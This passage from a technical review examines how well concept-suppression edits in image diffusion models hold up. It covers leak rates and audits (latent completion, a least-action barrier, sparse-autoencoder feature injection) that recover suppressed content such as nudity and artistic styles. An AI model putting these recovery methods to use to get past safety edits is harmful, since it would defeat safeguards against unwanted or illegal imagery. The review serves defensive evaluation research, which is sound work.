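A generator that produces only noise has a leak rate of zero. Less extreme cases occur in practice. Zhu tried to reduce the number of churches that the RECE-edited model still generated by making further edits to its weights. The table compares several of these edits. The last column is the Fréchet inception distance between images generated from unrelated prompts before and after each further edit.

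| Further edit | Churches found | Change in unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | – |
| Main version | 2.1% | 89 |
| Gentler version | 2.3% | 61 |
| Stronger version | 1.4% | 90 |
| Version protecting fewer other prompts | 0.07% | 288 |

The last version left one church in 1,500 pictures, by far the lowest leak rate, but it badly damaged everything else. Its pictures also matched their prompts much less well. Their CLIP score fell by 0.068, compared with a score of about 0.26 for unmodified Stable Diffusion. The gentler version leaked about as much as the main one and did less damage, so choosing by leak rate alone would have picked the wrong edit there too. The distances look large partly because Zhu used only 512 pictures, which inflates this measure. A single UCE edit gave a distance of 46 with little sign of real damage.

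Image-quality scores can improve even when suppression damages content it was meant to leave alone. Wei and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance between generated pictures and ordinary photographs, where a lower value is supposed to mean better quality. When ESD suppressed artistic styles, the distance fell from 111 to 86. In the same tests, the share of other styles that a classifier could recognise fell from 67.5% to 31.3%. The score probably improved because pictures that have lost their style look more like photographs. It is better to compare the pictures with the unmodified model's pictures for the same harmless prompts, and to check that each one still shows what its prompt asks for.

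Wei and colleagues also tested for changes in social bias by checking whether pictures of "a person" resembled pictures of men or of white people more closely than those of other groups. They conclude that ESD increased both gender and ethnic bias. Their CLIP-based scores support this for gender, where the gap rose from 0.005 to as much as 0.014, but the ethnic gaps stayed the same or shrank.

### Content that testers may not generate

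Measuring a leak rate means generating the suppressed content, which can be a crime. In the United Kingdom, it is illegal to create child sexual abuse images, including with AI. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Act allows the Secretary of State to permit organisations to possess generators adapted for making such images, for purposes such as testing what they can do. The testing defence that the government proposed in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Without official permission, even well-intentioned testers can measure leak rates only for lawful content, such as adult nudity, and need other evidence about the rest.

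## Measuring what the model can still produce

A leak rate covers only the prompts a tester has tried. To estimate what the model can still produce, researchers also intervene in the denoising process and check whether the suppressed concept appears. The audits below start from a partly denoised image of the concept, steer the sampling towards it, or add activations associated with it. All of them involve generating images of the concept, so the legal limits on testing still apply.

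### Finishing a picture of the concept

*Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the audit on which Lu and colleagues based their completion test. The original model starts a picture and the edited model finishes it. If the suppressed concept appears, Sharma and colleagues conclude that the edit concealed the concept without removing it. In one example, nudity returned in a model edited with ESD-u after the original model had carried out only about 9% of the steps. In another, Van Gogh's style returned in a model edited with ESD-x after 25%.

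Two scores measure whether the concept has returned in a finished picture. Both use a classifier trained to distinguish the original model's pictures of the concept from the edited model's pictures for the same prompt. The concept confidence score is the classifier's probability that the finished picture belongs with the original model's, so a high score means the concept has returned. The concept retrieval score compares the finished picture's features with those of the edited model's pictures, so a high score means the concept has stayed away.

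The published definitions are inconsistent, especially for the retrieval score. Sharma and colleagues define it as (2/π)·arctan(s), where s is a cosine similarity. Because s is at most 1, the score can't exceed 0.5, yet Deng and colleagues report values up to 0.85. They also describe the score as similarity to a picture of the concept but treat high values as evidence of removal, which would be backwards. The confidence score is easier to interpret, although one of Sharma and colleagues' formulas for it has the opposite sign from their explanation.

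Deng and colleagues audit the edited model with an empty prompt. They take images of the concept generated by the original model, add noise up to 60% of the full schedule, and let the edited model denoise them. The table shows their results for SDXL edited to suppress ten kinds of object at once.

| Method | Objects recognised, ordinary prompts | Success of Ring-A-Bell attack | Concept confidence in the audit |
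|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 99.2% | – |
| ESD | 77.8% | 84.7% | 0.85 |
| MACE | 64.3% | 78.5% | 0.74 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.3% | 69.7% | 0.69 |
| STEREO | 72.2% | 68.2% | 0.62 |
| AVCE | 8.2% | 14.5% | 0.18 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that methods built to resist adversarial prompts, such as AdvUnlearn and STEREO, still leave the concept in the model. This table is weak evidence of hidden capacity, because both methods also failed on about 70% of ordinary pictures. Their golf ball test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is better evidence, because such methods blocked adversarial prompts but the audit still brought out the ball's visual features. UCE and RECE have no audit scores on SDXL objects because suppressing ten objects at once ruined the model.

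AVCE, Deng and colleagues' own method, edits self-attention as well as cross-attention. It first searches for text embeddings that revive the concept and applies its cross-attention edit at the weakest point it finds. It then trains the self-attention layers so that the model makes the same prediction for the concept's prompt and the empty prompt, even with the original cross-attention weights restored.

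AVCE also had the lowest confidence scores for nudity (0.21) and artistic styles (0.15), and on FLUX.1 it scored 0.29 for objects. Its CLIP score for everyday captions on SDXL fell only from 31.6 to 30.6. However, its training penalises much the same residue that the audit measures, so a good score is less independent evidence for AVCE than for the other methods. Deng and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning brings the concept back.

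### The least-action barrier

Zhu starts from the probability that the edited model produces the concept. Let P be the distribution of whole denoising paths, and let E be the set of paths whose final picture a detector accepts as showing the concept. The barrier is

B = −log P(E)

A probability of 1% gives a barrier of 4.6 nats, and one in a million gives 13.8.

The barrier also equals the minimum effort needed to steer every path to the concept. Suppose the sampler adds standard normal noise at each step, and an auditor adds a push u to that noise. The shifted noise has a KL divergence of ½‖u‖² from the original noise. If we measure effort by summing ½‖u‖² over each path and averaging over paths, the total is KL(Q‖P), where Q is the distribution of paths with the pushes.

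If the pushes always lead to the concept, Q contains only paths in E. For those paths, P(path) = P(E)·P(path|E), so

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P(·|E)) − log P(E)

The first term on the right can't be negative, and it is zero when Q contains the concept's paths in the same proportions as the original distribution. A theorem from control theory guarantees that suitable pushes can produce this Q if they can respond to the random noise along the way. The minimum control effort is then exactly −log P(E).

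The practical estimate is looser. Zhu uses a sampler without random noise and searches for one push at each of 20 steps. An optimiser reduces the total push, measured in nats, while a penalty steers the picture towards one that both CLIP and DINOv2 recognise as the concept. The result no longer has a fixed relation to the probability. For example, if the outcome is a standard normal number and the concept appears above 2, the true barrier is 3.8 nats. Pushing a starting value of 0 up to 2 takes only 2 nats, while a poor search could give an estimate far above 3.8.

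The nudity results show how far apart the two quantities can be. The last column converts the leak rates from sampled pictures into nats.

| Method | Estimated barrier | Leak rate | −log of leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | near 0 | 85.5% | 0.16 |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 1.81 |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 2.32 |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 4.27 |

Taken literally, ESD's barrier of 75.5 nats would mean a probability of about 10⁻³³. The estimates also fell by about 40% when the search ran for 150 rounds instead of 60, and they varied across repeated searches with a standard deviation of 8 to 38 nats. Zhu therefore claims only that the barriers rank models correctly.

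The evidence for the ranking comes from 18 combinations of a method and a concept. Zhu measured the barriers and the leak rates with different detectors, which prevents errors in a shared detector from creating the relationship. The rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would mean a higher barrier always went with less leakage. Among pairs of methods that suppressed the same concept, 18 differed in both measures, and in all 18 the method with the higher barrier leaked less.

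The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Eleven of the pairs include SLD, which hardly suppresses anything under explicit prompts, so any sensible measure would rank it last. Five of the other seven compare UCE with its extension RECE, which leaked less every time. A much simpler measure, how far an edit moved the key and value matrices, ordered 18 of 19 pairs correctly. But it requires the original weights and can't assess methods that leave the weights unchanged, so the barrier still has practical advantages.

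Comparisons between concepts are less reliable. After UCE suppressed gas pumps, the barrier was 286, higher than any in the table, but gas pumps still appeared in 26% of pictures.

Zhu used the audit to guide the further edits to the church model, and repaired other edited models the same way. The repair finds text embeddings that reproduce both the pictures that the barrier search reached and ordinary pictures that leaked, then applies UCE's formula to those embeddings. The table compares the resulting leak rates with those from applying the formula to other embeddings.

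| Embeddings used in the repair | Nudity, UCE | Churches, RECE | Golf balls, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.2% | 7.1% | about 81% |
| From the audit | 0.0% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| The same number of random ones | 1.4% | 8.8% | 53.8% |
| The concept's name | 7.1% | 28.5% | – |

Random embeddings also removed most of the nudity, so that result is weak evidence for the audit. For churches and golf balls, the audit's embeddings were clearly better than random ones. The church repair still missed two of the four criteria that Zhu had set in advance, one for leakage and one for damage to unrelated pictures. No comparison used the leaked pictures alone, so it's unclear how much the barrier search contributed.

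The same pushes might eventually help to measure leaks that are too rare to count. Sampling with the pushes produces the concept more often, and weighting each path by the ratio of its probability without them to its probability with them corrects for this. In a two-dimensional toy model, Zhu estimated a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. Of the two methods, only counting has demonstrated results for image generators.

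### Adding features from the original model

Shi and colleagues audit the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a long list of activations with a few features. Its encoder turns the activations h into feature values z and sets all but the K largest to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations as

h ≈ Wz + b

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and training minimises the squared reconstruction error. In this audit, K is 32 and there are four times as many features as activations, so a layer with 1,280 activations has 5,120 features, of which at most 32 are active at any position. Ideally, a single feature will represent something recognisable, such as fur.

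SAE-Audit trains its autoencoders only on the original model. It compares pairs of prompts that describe the same scene but differ in the concept, such as a cat versus a dog. In each of three layers, it selects ten features that responded strongly to the concept in the original model and more weakly after suppression. It then adds the original model's average response on those features to the edited model's activations, at every position and step. This is a mean shift towards the concept, opposite in direction to the one Mean-AcT uses for suppression and limited to 30 features. The control adds the same values to 30 other features chosen at random.

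Shi and colleagues tested six weight-editing methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough pictures in which the original model drew the concept and the edited one did not. The researchers counted a concept as recovered if the selected features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. The table gives results for the better of two rules for choosing layers, and for a simpler probe that adds the whole difference between average activations.

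| Kind of concept | Combinations recovered | Success, selected features | Success, whole difference | Success, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 of 23 | 68% | 20% | 4% |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 66% | 18% | 5% |
| Styles | 5 of 19 | 24% | 37% | 1% |
| Characters and logos | 7 of 20 | 17% | 4% | 1% |

Recovery varied widely among individual styles and characters, which the averages don't show. The selected features never recovered Monet's style and usually failed to recover Pikachu, but they recovered Seurat's style in all five combinations and produced Stormtroopers in up to 78% of pictures. Counting a success under either layer rule raises the total from 37 to 40 combinations, including nine of the 20 for characters and logos.

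Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory, partly because they used some test results when choosing the settings. For cats suppressed with UCE, the original test had a 76% success rate. In a new test with settings fixed in advance, a detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, and in none of the 48 from the random control. The new test also used a rebuilt version of the audit and did not filter the prompts, so the lower rate has several possible causes. In a small pilot on FLUX.1-schnell with a dog breed, the selected features did little better than random ones, succeeding in 11 of 48 pictures compared with 8.

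People also judged a small sample of the cat pictures. They recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the selected features, and in 10 of those 12 the rest of the scene also matched the prompt. With random features, they recognised a cat in 2 of 20, and the rest of the scene matched in 1 of those. These judgements are better evidence than a detector score that the pictures show a cat, but they cover only one concept and one method.

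The weakened features may not be the best ones to test. When Shi and colleagues chose the features for cats by another method, keeping the layers and strength the same, the success rate rose from 8 of 48 to 21 of 48. The audit can therefore fail because the wrong features were tested, even when the model can still draw the concept.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders less directly, by measuring how many of the most active features stay the same after suppression. A low overlap for a concept shows that the model responds differently to the concept's prompt, but not whether it could still draw the concept if the original features became active again.

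### The supplied-information objection

Each audit gives the model information about the concept. The latent-space audit supplies a noisy picture of it, the barrier search uses detectors that recognise it, and SAE-Audit adds activations from a model that can draw it. An audit may therefore succeed because the model can use this information, even if the model kept none of its own.

The objection is most serious for the latent-space audit. Under the usual noise schedule for SDXL, a latent at 60% of the schedule is about 0.4 times the clean latent plus 0.92 times the noise. Suppose a model knows only that some pattern has variance v across pictures in general. Its best linear estimate restores, on average, this share of the pattern:

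0.16v/(0.16v + 0.84)

A broad shape that covers much of the picture might have a variance of 100, and the model would restore it to 95% of its strength. It would restore a fine detail with a variance of 1 to only 16%. A model that had never seen a golf ball could therefore finish a white sphere on grass, though it might miss the dimples. Sharma and colleagues partly concede this, since one of their formal results applies only when the latent already contains significant information about the concept.

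SAE-Audit doesn't supply a picture, but the activations it adds can introduce a concept the prompt doesn't ask for. Shi and colleagues applied cat features to 40 prompts for dogs, and a detector found a cat in 29 of the resulting pictures, compared with 3 when random features were used. The edited model still had to turn those activations into fur, ears and eyes, so the result suggests that it keeps some ability to draw cats, but not that it could have produced the activations itself.

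Shi and colleagues ran controls with random features for every combination they audited. These controls show that a disturbance of the same size doesn't usually produce the concept. But random features contain no particular information about cats, so their failure doesn't show whether the selected features revealed information still in the model or supplied information it lacked. Controls with features for a different concept, which succeeded in only 4% of pictures on average, have the same limitation.

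Zhu's barrier answers the objection in principle by measuring the information that steering supplies. If a model needs a lot of steering to reach the concept, the barrier is high, and success isn't evidence of easy recovery. By the exact identity, the barrier equals the concept's negative log-probability. The practical estimates preserve only the ranking, so they can show that one edited model needs more steering than another, but not how much of the concept comes from the steering.

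The most direct check would be to run the same audit on a model trained from the start without pictures of the concept. If that model finished half-made golf balls as often as the edited one, the audit would be measuring general drawing ability. The comparison would also help to interpret low scores. If AVCE's 0.18 were well below that model's score, this would suggest that AVCE actively blocks golf balls rather than simply lacking information about them. Sharma and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, Zhu and Shi and colleagues don't report this comparison. Training a second large generator on filtered data would take a lot of compute, but a small generator would be enough for a first test.

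A test can also supply the model with less information. Lu and colleagues' added-noise test changes only the randomness of sampling and keeps the ordinary prompt. In one example, it recovered churches after two text-based attacks had failed. Shi and colleagues ran the test with 24 sampler settings and kept the best picture for each prompt. It succeeded in 39% of cases on average and recovered the concept in 38 of the 67 combinations. Because choosing one picture from 24 supplies at most log 24, or 3.2 nats, of information, the test provides some of the best evidence that edited models keep part of a concept. However, repeated attempts also give the detector more chances to be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per picture, at least one of 24 independent pictures would trigger the detector 21% of the time.

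### Negative results

When an audit fails to recover a concept, the result applies only to the probe, layers and strengths that the auditor tried. For example, the selected features failed to recover Monet's style after any of the six suppression methods, but adding the whole difference between average activations revived it in 88% of pictures after suppression with ESD-u. These pictures often had the right brushwork but not the right composition, so the recovery was incomplete.

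Shi and colleagues also trained a new text token for each concept on 25 pictures from the original model. With these tokens, the edited models produced the intended concept in 66% of test pictures on average. The models produced even Van Gogh's style and Pikachu, which Shi and colleagues' audit had mostly failed to recover. Training on pictures supplies far more information than 30 features do, so this result shows that the models can be made to draw these concepts again but doesn't measure how much they had retained.

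Zhu found that some models with high barriers were still easy to break by optimising the text input. The barrier estimate depends on the search used and its starting prompt, so it can miss an easier route.

### Audits of activation transport

These four papers mainly audit weight edits, and also SLD, which acts on sampling. None audits an activation-transport method such as AcT, LinEAS or CAT.

A model that uses one of these methods is the original model when its transport maps are switched off, so no audit is needed to show that its residual capacity is complete. Auditors still need to measure how much steering it takes to bring out the concept while the maps are running. The barrier could measure this if the search included the maps in every denoising step. AcT's transport support rule might make the search harder, because small changes in an activation can suddenly switch a map on or off.

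The other two audits would be harder to interpret. CAT's gates are trained on activations from ordinary prompts, so a noisy picture with an empty prompt might not open them. The audit would then find the concept because the map never ran. SAE-Audit could succeed against a mean shift simply by adding back what the map had subtracted.
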